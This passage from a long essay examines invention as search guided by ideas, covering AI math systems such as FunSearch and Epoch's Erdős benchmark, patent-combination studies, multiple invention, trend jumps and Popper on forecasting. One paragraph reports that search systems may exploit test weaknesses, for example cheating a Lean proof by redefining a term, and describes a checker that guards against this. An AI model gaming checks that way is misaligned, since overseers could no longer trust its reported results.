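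A search of this kind went through about a million programs and found a collection of 512 cards, each with eight features, when the previous record was 496. Checking that it contains no set is easy, because any two cards determine the third that would complete a set. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and look up whether each pair's third card is in the collection.

Most of the language model's suggestions were useless, and the test selected the good ones, much as in Donald Campbell's theory of variation and selection. But the researchers had made the search far easier by looking for short rules instead of collections. They could also read the rules. On a related problem, they noticed that a successful program had produced a symmetrical solution, and they used this insight to restrict later searches to symmetrical solutions, which gave better results.

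Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

### Why the test has to be fast and reliable

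At BASF's maximum rate of 75 catalyst tests a week, testing a million candidates would take about 256 years. FunSearch also received a score for every program, which distinguished slightly better rules from slightly worse ones. Lean, the proof-checking language, only accepts or rejects. It can check the steps of a long proof separately, which helps, but a correct step may not bring the proof closer to completion.

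The reliability of the test matters more as the search gets larger. A test that wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000 will accept about 100 in a million. A system that selects for high scores may also find and exploit the test's weaknesses. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several ways to cheat with a Lean proof, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Its checker therefore compares the statement with a trusted copy and reruns the whole proof from scratch.

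Even a perfect proof checker leaves some work to people. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

### Ranking the candidates

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) presents an economic model of this kind of search. A design either includes or leaves out each of *N* components, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs. A predictive model, which may be a person's intuition or an AI system, estimates each design's chance of success. The inventor tests designs from most to least promising, stopping at the first success or when the next test would cost more than its expected payoff.

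Suppose 5 designs in 1,000 work, and a success is worth 50 times the cost of a test. A test is worth running only if it has at least a 2% chance of success. The table compares three predictive models, treating test results as independent.

| Prediction | Chance of success for each of the top 20 designs | Chance of finding one that works | Average number of tests | Average profit, as a share of the prize |
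|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | No test is worthwhile | 0 | 0% |
| Weak | 5% | 64% | 13 | 38% |
| Good | 20% | 99% | 5 | 89% |

Better prediction can make an unprofitable search profitable without any change to the designs or the test. But if each test takes a month, the inventor with good predictions still waits about five months on average, no matter how quickly a computer ranks the designs. Testing all 20 designs at once would take one month but cost four times as much on average. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing, for example in laboratories where robots run the experiments.

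In their model, the hazard rate, or the chance that the next test succeeds, falls with each failure because the search ranks the candidates and tries the best ones first. In the laboratory that tests 3,000 substances in no particular order, it rose with each failure, as long as the list held a solution.

The model assumes that the design space is already defined. In 2023 the three researchers who proposed it thought this assumption fit most uses of AI in discovery, and that a search through combinations of ideas would suit systems closer to human intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to fit within a predefined design space.

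### Sixty-eight open problems

In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure that rate with problems posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, selected some of the 652 still open in August 2026, and these became a set of 68 conjectures. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

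Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures and that four other models solved none. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, and could revise it until Lean's checker accepted it or the budget ran out.

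With larger budgets and further attempts, Astra solved three more problems. One, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, the maximum can be smaller if *n* is large enough.

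The computing for these five solutions cost over $220,000, including 172 failed attempts at other problems. OpenAI had reported a total cost of $2,000 for ten results it published in August, presumably excluding failures. But Epoch's test probably understates what the models can do, because formalising a proof can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

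The same model did far better on problems whose answers people already knew. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

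The Erdős results also soon went out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to something OpenAI chose to publish. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with a model the company sells.

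Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a somewhat higher share, about 42% of the main results. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

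OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt matters here because an expert in the field can put a good deal of insight into a prompt.

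### New ideas or old ones joined together

Mathematicians who examined the August results found a lot of recombination of existing ideas. One result showed that not every group, an algebraic structure, can be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge group theorist, was stunned until he and his colleagues traced the key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the second paper, still called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes such successes to patience in assembling the pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. It also reports that another mathematician, Stephen Miller, accused OpenAI of using one of his arguments without credit.

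Bloom is more cautious about drawing this line. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom nevertheless calls AI's solutions to three well-studied Erdős problems a watershed, and he expected most solutions to his 68 problems to contain important new ideas. He has since published informal sketches of Astra's five proofs, which he describes as placeholders until mathematicians have digested the proofs themselves.

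The October release included a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a proof by a person would have been "an instant Fields Medal". But *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that this work also drew on existing techniques developed by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł.

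Levent Alpöge's timeline for his proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, as thezvi reports it, covers less than six weeks, starting with an announcement in OpenAI's release. Alpöge needed to replace a step in Stepanov's older method that uses calculus and does not work for whole numbers. He and Claude found a replacement in a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as astonishing, and mathematicians would surely have called it an insight if a colleague had made it. It may have followed many failed attempts, as Campbell thought all such flashes of insight do. Alpöge cannot settle the matter because he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, as he admits in a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

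### Research without an automatic test

What an AI system contributed is often harder to establish outside mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether an enzyme works, but not who first had the idea. By the group's account, Claude started with much of the answer, so the case is weak evidence that it can make such discoveries by itself.

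Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and these authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents could write and run experiments, so the difficulty seems to have been deciding which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant.

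In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has an interest in the result. The measure also covers a lot of work with a clear numerical goal, such as making a program faster, which suits machine search well. The percentage could therefore rise a long way without showing that Claude has new ideas about what to study.

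### Whether people remain necessary

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues in the Taipei Times that even very capable AI would not be humanity's last invention. An invention must go through stages such as experiments, manufacture and regulatory approval, and the slowest stage limits the pace. If a new drug takes 12 years and finding the molecule takes four, finding it instantly would still leave eight. Frey adds that much practical knowledge exists only in people's routines, which is why foreign delegations had to visit Henry Ford's factories to learn how they worked. He also argues that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, not just people working without it. To show that machines have blind spots, he cites an amateur who beat top Go programs in 2023 by steering them into unusual positions.

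The best reply to Frey is that better ideas can ease a bottleneck without removing it. About 12% of drug candidates win approval, so companies put roughly eight into trials for each new drug. If AI tripled the approval rate, the same hospitals and regulators could deliver three times as many drugs without faster trials. AI has not done this yet, but Frey's argument does not rule it out. His Go example is also less convincing than it looks, because the researchers had trained another program to find the Go program's weakness.

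Frey is more convincing about how soon inventions will affect ordinary life. Most of the obstacles he describes arise after somebody has had the idea. Mathematics has few of them because it needs no factories or clinical trials, but even there, people have become the slow part of the process. Alpöge says a machine-written draft of his proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### The space and the test

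In one sense, mathematicians have always known the search space for proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, so a computer could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. This would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. But with 1,000 possible words there are 10³⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, so the method is useless without a way to rank them. Language models provide a ranking, and Lean provides a reliable test. Research on enzymes or on AI itself has slower tests, and for some questions the only test is an expert's opinion.

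### How many candidates they tried

FunSearch tried about a million programs. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, but that figure doesn't count the approaches to each problem. Across all of Epoch's attempts, Astra solved one of the five Erdős problems in six of six tries, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and each of the last two in one of three.

### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

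In some cases, machine search has already done what would otherwise have needed somebody with an unusual mixture of knowledge. The two papers behind the result on groups had both been available since 2019, but no mathematician had combined them in the right way. A machine that can read the literature and try many combinations did. The solutions also don't seem to depend on one lucky thought. Bloom's first impression is that Astra's four proofs of one conjecture contain three different arguments.

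However, people posed nearly all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. A system that proves a difficult theorem has presumably found many such statements, so AI systems now have part of this skill. There is much less evidence that they can choose a fruitful question.

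### What a contemporary could have forecast

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon". This was a fair summary of its results, but eight weeks later a quarter of its problems had solutions. The general trend gave reason to expect rapid progress, since AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 had risen from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

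Forecasts for particular problems were much worse. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even the weaker Riemann result proved in his lifetime. On 22 October Dunn thought it was too early to say whether that result would help with the full hypothesis, which Alpöge proved within a month. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before the announcement. When asked, Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

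Forecasters then moved the other way. According to thezvi, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

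## What the cases have in common, and what larger samples show

The table brings together the answers to the four questions for all seven cases.

| Case | Space and test beforehand | Candidates tried | Main idea, and whether more searching could have replaced it | What a contemporary could have forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Materials known; Edison added resistance and running costs to the test | About 20 materials by late October 1879, roughly 1,260 lamps by July 1880 | High resistance for a shared network; hard to replace | Little in 1878; after the first thread lamp, a product within a year or two |
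| Ammonia | Both known; theory gave the highest possible yield | At most 2,700 tests before the key patent, about 20,000 in all | High pressure; hard to replace | Little in 1905, a factory date by 1911 |
| Aeroplane | Parts known since 1799; no good test of them until 1901 | 85 recorded craft in a century, 30 to 50 wing models in formal tests | Active control by the pilot; replaceable only by many dangerous flights | The decade, from engine weights, but not the year |
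| Chain reaction | Elements known; the test came from the idea itself | 63 elements by Fermi's group, two closely by Szilard | A chain of neutrons; hard to replace | Almost nothing before January 1939, a good deal afterwards |
| Medicines | Almost endless space; slow final test, unreliable substitutes | Hundreds of arsenic compounds, over 10,000 soil strains | Where to look and which target to choose; more screening has mostly not replaced these | Total approvals, but not which drug would succeed |
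| Neural networks | Both known for weights; for designs, a clear but expensive test | 840,000 weight adjustments for AlexNet, at least 400 language models | Backpropagation, irreplaceable; the transformer, replaceable after four years or more | A model's loss, but not its abilities |
| AI systems that search | Both known for proofs; elsewhere often no automatic test | About a million programs for FunSearch | Often a new combination of old ideas, which a machine can now find | A rising trend, but not which problem would fall next |

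In all seven cases, somebody had an idea that determined what to search for or how to recognise success. This is weaker evidence for conceptual insight than it seems, because people rarely search without some idea of what they want, and it is easy to pick out the important idea afterwards.

People also learned from searches that they needed a new idea, as four cases clearly show. Edison's platinum melted sooner than expected, the Swedish ore worked better than expected, the Wrights' 1901 glider produced less lift than expected, and Hahn and Strassmann found barium where they expected radium. Each result contradicted what the searchers believed, and explaining it changed what they did next.

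The right candidate can also fail its first trial, as carbon, iron and Ehrlich's compound 606 all did. A laboratory that has tried everything on its list therefore has less reason to give up than it would if its tests were reliable.

The order of events varied considerably between cases. Chemists knew how ammonia forms about a century before they had a practical catalyst, while Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction more than five years before he had an element for it. Several of the main ideas behind neural networks came decades before computers were fast enough to use them. But in the four older physical inventions, forecasts improved at a similar point, once somebody had a candidate that nearly worked and a quick way to measure it.

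The other three cases fit the table badly. Drug research is a whole industry, so it has no single date of success. Neural networks are still changing, and AI systems that search are more a method of inventing than an invention. The four that fit well are famous successes, so they cannot show how common any of these patterns is.

### Inventions made more than once

Several people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time, which historians call simultaneous or multiple invention. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) adds the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed separately in the 1930s.

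In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. Kelly (2010) says in *Convergence* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them. They concluded that inventions become inevitable when the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance.

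Robert Merton, another sociologist, took up the argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), adding that several investigators must also be paying attention to the problem. Elsewhere he argued that many discoveries made by only one person would also have been made by others, who stopped work when they heard the news. The legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. He says the real exceptions often came from an accident or experimental error, as penicillin did.

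If several people were about to succeed, the date of the invention depended more on the conditions they shared than on any one person. If five teams each have a 10% chance of success in any year, losing one delays the first success by only about half a year on average. A forecaster can then pay less attention to individual inventors and more to conditions such as engine weight.

But it is hard to know when the conditions are complete. The scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov worked out the same device in Moscow at about the same time, so the maser was also a multiple invention.

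Lists of multiple inventions have several problems as evidence. One is that almost any invention has several inventors if it is described broadly enough. Swan and Edison usually count as independent inventors of the incandescent lamp, but Swan's lamp of 1879 was unsuitable for a shared network.

Independent inventors may also be reacting to the same news. Three groups detected the neutrons from fission in early 1939 because they had all heard about Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, which had come as a surprise. Simultaneous success can show that the last step was predictable without showing that the earlier steps were.

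The most serious problem is that these lists leave out ideas that came only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy therefore looks at studies that also counted those. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. From this, Clancy estimates that the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit almost all their protein models in one database, and more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of those proteins. Only about 0.02% of US patents were involved in formal disputes over who was first.

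These rates imply that when an idea is abandoned, often nobody else will publish it for decades. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. At 10% a year, this falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

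Potter's evidence fits this explanation. He checked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rival inventors, and (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes his conclusion that multiple invention is "extremely common". His list consists of inventions people still remember, while Clancy's rates mostly cover ordinary papers and patents.

Clancy considers the most fragile ideas to be those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. When the Soviet Union opened up around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Ye's two papers on the zeta function, which nobody combined for a quarter of a century, may be a similar case. Forecasts are therefore much safer for a well-known goal with many competitors than for an idea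 whose value nobody has noticed.

### Inventions as combinations of old parts

Patents are a much larger sample and include thousands of forgotten inventions. US patent examiners give each patent one or more of about 161,000 codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treats these codes as building blocks and counts how often a patent between 1790 and 2010 used a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used.

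About 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and this share stayed almost constant for two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but new combinations kept growing in step with the number of patents. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had only one code, compared with about 12% now. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention proceeds almost entirely by recombining existing technologies.

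Inventors do not try combinations at random, however, since 40% of patents reuse an old combination and random choices would almost never repeat one. They also often combine related technologies. In about half of the patents with several codes, all the codes now fall in one broad class of technology, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

A blind search would be hopeless because ideas can be combined in too many ways. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy points out that if an invention can include or leave out each of 266 ideas, there are about as many possible combinations as atoms in the observable universe. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never entered an inventor's mind. Recombination therefore doesn't explain how people choose what to combine.

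Part of the answer is that they choose fairly predictably. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, built a model from earlier patents and papers that scores combinations by how well the parts fit together and how often people use them. They then gave it real combinations from the following year alongside random ones. For patents from 1979 to 2017, it ranked the real combination higher about 95% of the time. This sounds more impressive than it is, because many random combinations are absurd. (Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso.)

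Shi and Evans also found that the least expected patents were about twice as likely as a random patent to become hits, meaning the most cited 10%, so about 20% of them did. The effect was larger in biomedical papers, where those that were surprising in both their content and the journals they drew on were about five times as likely to become hits.

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) later reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*. They sorted US patents into 438 broad classes, which can form 95,703 pairs. For each pair and year, they estimated how likely the two classes were to appear together on a patent for the first time. They called such a link suspenseful if the estimate had passed a threshold at some point before the link occurred, and surprising if the estimate was below the threshold in the year before.

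By 2015 inventors had linked 63,696 of the pairs. Of these links, 84% were suspenseful and 26% were surprising. These figures include 14% that were both, because the score had risen and then fallen again. Patents that made surprising links were less likely than average to be among the most cited 5%, and had lower market value. Patents that made long-expected links did better than average on both measures.

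The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Kwon and colleagues considered only the first link between two broad classes, while Shi and Evans scored a patent's whole combination. A patent can therefore combine familiar classes in a very unusual way. Both studies also rely heavily on citations, which measure attention better than importance.

The expected links that had not yet formed are more informative for forecasting. There were about 20,000 of them at any time, and over the 175 years from 1840, about 306 a year formed, or roughly 1.5%. Kwon and colleagues could often tell that two fields would link, but a prediction that a particular pair would do so in a particular year would nearly always have been wrong.

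Patent codes also cannot record a new concept. Kwon and colleagues describe Edison's lamp with four classes: carbon compositions, shaping of materials, distillation and electric lamps. (They connect distillation with an inert gas, although Edison's lamp had a vacuum.) None of these classes shows that the filament needed high resistance, or why, and Swan's lamp would have fitted much the same description.

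The coding system obscures even the new concepts that get their own code. Examiners also add each new code to earlier patents that used the technology, so the records describe old inventions in later terms. One code covers certain uses of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at temperatures above 30 kelvin. Physicists had thought superconductivity at those temperatures impossible, but the code counts as one, the same as a code for a new kind of hinge.

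Youn and colleagues compare codes to words, which suggests another reading of the slowdown after 1870. People can keep writing new theories in a language that no longer adds many words. The patent studies are good evidence that inventions reuse existing parts, but they offer little evidence about whether the inventor needed an insight to see how the parts fitted together.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

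Another approach is to look for inventions that abruptly changed a measured trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

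The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a century. Many of these came from trends with sparse or noisy data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events that produced a jump of over a century and clearly departed from the earlier trend. Grace's tentative explanations fall into four rough groups.

| Likely cause | Events |
|---|---|
| A new physical phenomenon or class of materials | Nuclear weapons; a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin |
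| A faster technology finally able to cross the Atlantic | The first and second telegraph cables; the first non-stop flight; the intercontinental missile |
| Unusual ambition or demand | The steamship Great Eastern; the Paris Gun of the First World War; perhaps the Pyramid of Djoser |
| A new theory of design and a very useful place to build | The George Washington Bridge |

In an interview two years earlier, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Grace said that the two largest jumps then known, nuclear weapons and superconductors, were both like "discovering a new thing in nature". Most of the jumps in the final list have other explanations, which shows how easily two striking cases can suggest a pattern that does not hold more widely.

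The superconductor is the clearest example of a new idea giving researchers a new set of possibilities to search. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found it near that limit in a ceramic, a surprising kind of material. They tried similar ceramics and passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by nearly 6 kelvin a year.

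Other jumps needed no new idea when they happened. The Wrights' first aeroplane was about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved steadily, and the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in the same way, by watching rockets improve faster than planes.

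Famous new ideas also often left the trends almost unchanged. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous treatment already worked fairly well. Whether a trend jumps or stays smooth is therefore poor evidence of whether an invention needed an insight. Grace lists the connection between jumps and insights as an open question.

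About 32% of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to have one, so the true rate is probably lower. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is confirmed, forecasters who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress to follow.

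### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The choice of measure can create or remove a jump. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. One commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that people pick the time window and measure to fit a story. Case studies have the same weakness. A historian who starts Edison's story with the copper calculation will find an idea followed by a search, while one who starts with the dozens of platinum regulators will find a search that eventually led to an idea.

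Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more likely than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known war to his subjects and told some of them how it had ended. They judged that ending more probable than other subjects did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not been told. Anyone judging today whether more searching could have replaced an idea in 1879 or 1934 faces the same problem, so the fourth column of the table comparing the seven cases is the least reliable.

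Leaving out failures can distort the comparison even more. Suppose 100 inventors search without a new idea and five succeed, while ten others follow a new idea and five succeed. A historian who studies only the ten successes will think the two methods are equally good, although the second had ten times the success rate. The historian would see the same ten successes if 1,000 people had followed new ideas and only five had succeeded, even though the second method would then be the worse one.

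The best protection against selection bias is to choose the cases before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then count the failures. Bloom's 68 open Erdős problems are such a sample, though it is small and limited to mathematics. Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list of unsolved engineering problems in 1880 or 1930 and tracked what happened to each one.

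## Whether the arrival of a new idea can be forecast

Some philosophers think it is logically impossible to forecast a new idea, even with a complete record of past inventions and failures. Forecasters may still be able to estimate roughly how many new ideas will arrive, as insurers estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

### Popper and the invention of the wheel

Karl Popper set out the best-known argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued against historicism, by which he meant the belief that scientific laws let people predict the course of history, as Marxists claimed to do. The argument has five steps.

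1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists therefore have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

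The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper's short defence of it is that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that this was not a full proof, but said he had given one elsewhere, showing that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

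The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the prediction cannot come true, because predicting an invention in full means inventing it.

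MacIntyre limits his argument to *radically* new concepts. He says Jules Verne's flying machines are not a counterexample because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. If most inventions recombine existing parts, as the patent studies suggest, his argument applies only to the minority that need a new concept.

MacIntyre has a second argument, from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concludes that no program could pick out some of the statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because Church's result rules out only a method that works for every statement, and a program could still work for some of them. A forecaster can also be wrong sometimes and still be useful.

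### Describing the problem instead of the answer

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition, because he defines future knowledge as what people do not know yet. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

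This is a fair objection to the claim of a logical proof. But it doesn't help a forecaster much, because science has produced many surprises, as Mises Wire admits.

A forecaster can predict more by describing the problem without the answer. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took four. This prediction defines success without mentioning a wheel. Mathematicians likewise knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to prove without having one, and forecasters could attach a probability and a date to it. Neither Popper nor MacIntyre shows that such a probability must be worthless. MacIntyre accepts that researchers can explain how often discoveries happen in a given period.

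The method fails when nobody has stated the problem. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges. Five years earlier, nobody could have asked, except as fantasy, when physicists would find a way to photograph the bones in a living hand. For discoveries like this, a forecaster can at most estimate how many surprises a field will produce.

### One large insight or twenty small ones

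Suppose a problem needs one insight, which is equally likely to come in any year in which people are still waiting for it (a constant hazard rate). If the average wait is 20 years, the chance that nobody has had the idea after *t* years is e^(−*t*/20). The wait has a 5% chance of being shorter than about one year and a 5% chance of being longer than about 60, so the 90% range is about 1 to 60 years even for a forecaster who knows the hazard rate exactly. After 20 years without success, the average further wait is still 20 years, so past failure doesn't help predict how much longer the wait will be.

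Suppose the problem needs twenty smaller insights, one after another, each with an average wait of one year. The total wait still averages 20 years, but the 90% range shrinks to about 13 to 28 years because short and long waits partly cancel out.

| Insights needed, in sequence | Average wait for each | Average total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 1 to 60 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 4 to 47 years |
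| 5 | 4 years | 20 years | 8 to 37 years |
| 20 | 1 year | 20 years | 13 to 28 years |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 20 years | 17 to 23 years |

(The standard deviation, as a share of the average, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of insights.)

The narrow ranges depend on knowing how many insights are left. If the forecaster thinks 10 and 30 are equally likely, still at one a year, the average remains 20 years but the range widens to about 6 to 37. The narrow ranges also depend on the waits being independent, but a war or a funding cut can delay all of them at once.

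Many problems have several possible solutions, which improves the odds of solving them because only one has to work. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern argues that pessimists often fix on one way of building something, find a step that looks unlikely to work, and conclude that the whole thing will fail. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing material for a bomb at the same time because it needed only one to succeed.

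If a design has four steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole design has a 6% chance. If engineers have three independent ways of doing each step, the chance rises to 88% for each step and 59% for the whole design. Real alternatives are rarely so independent, because one obstacle can block several of them, but the critic's 6% is clearly too low.

More routes bring the expected date closer without making it easier to predict. If five independent routes each need one insight with an average wait of 100 years, the first success comes after 20 years on average, and the 90% range is again 1 to 60.

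### Moore's law and other cost trends

The twenty-insight model offers one explanation of why Moore's law was so regular, since chips improved through thousands of small advances. Another is that from the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps based on the trend, and companies planned their research to keep up with it.

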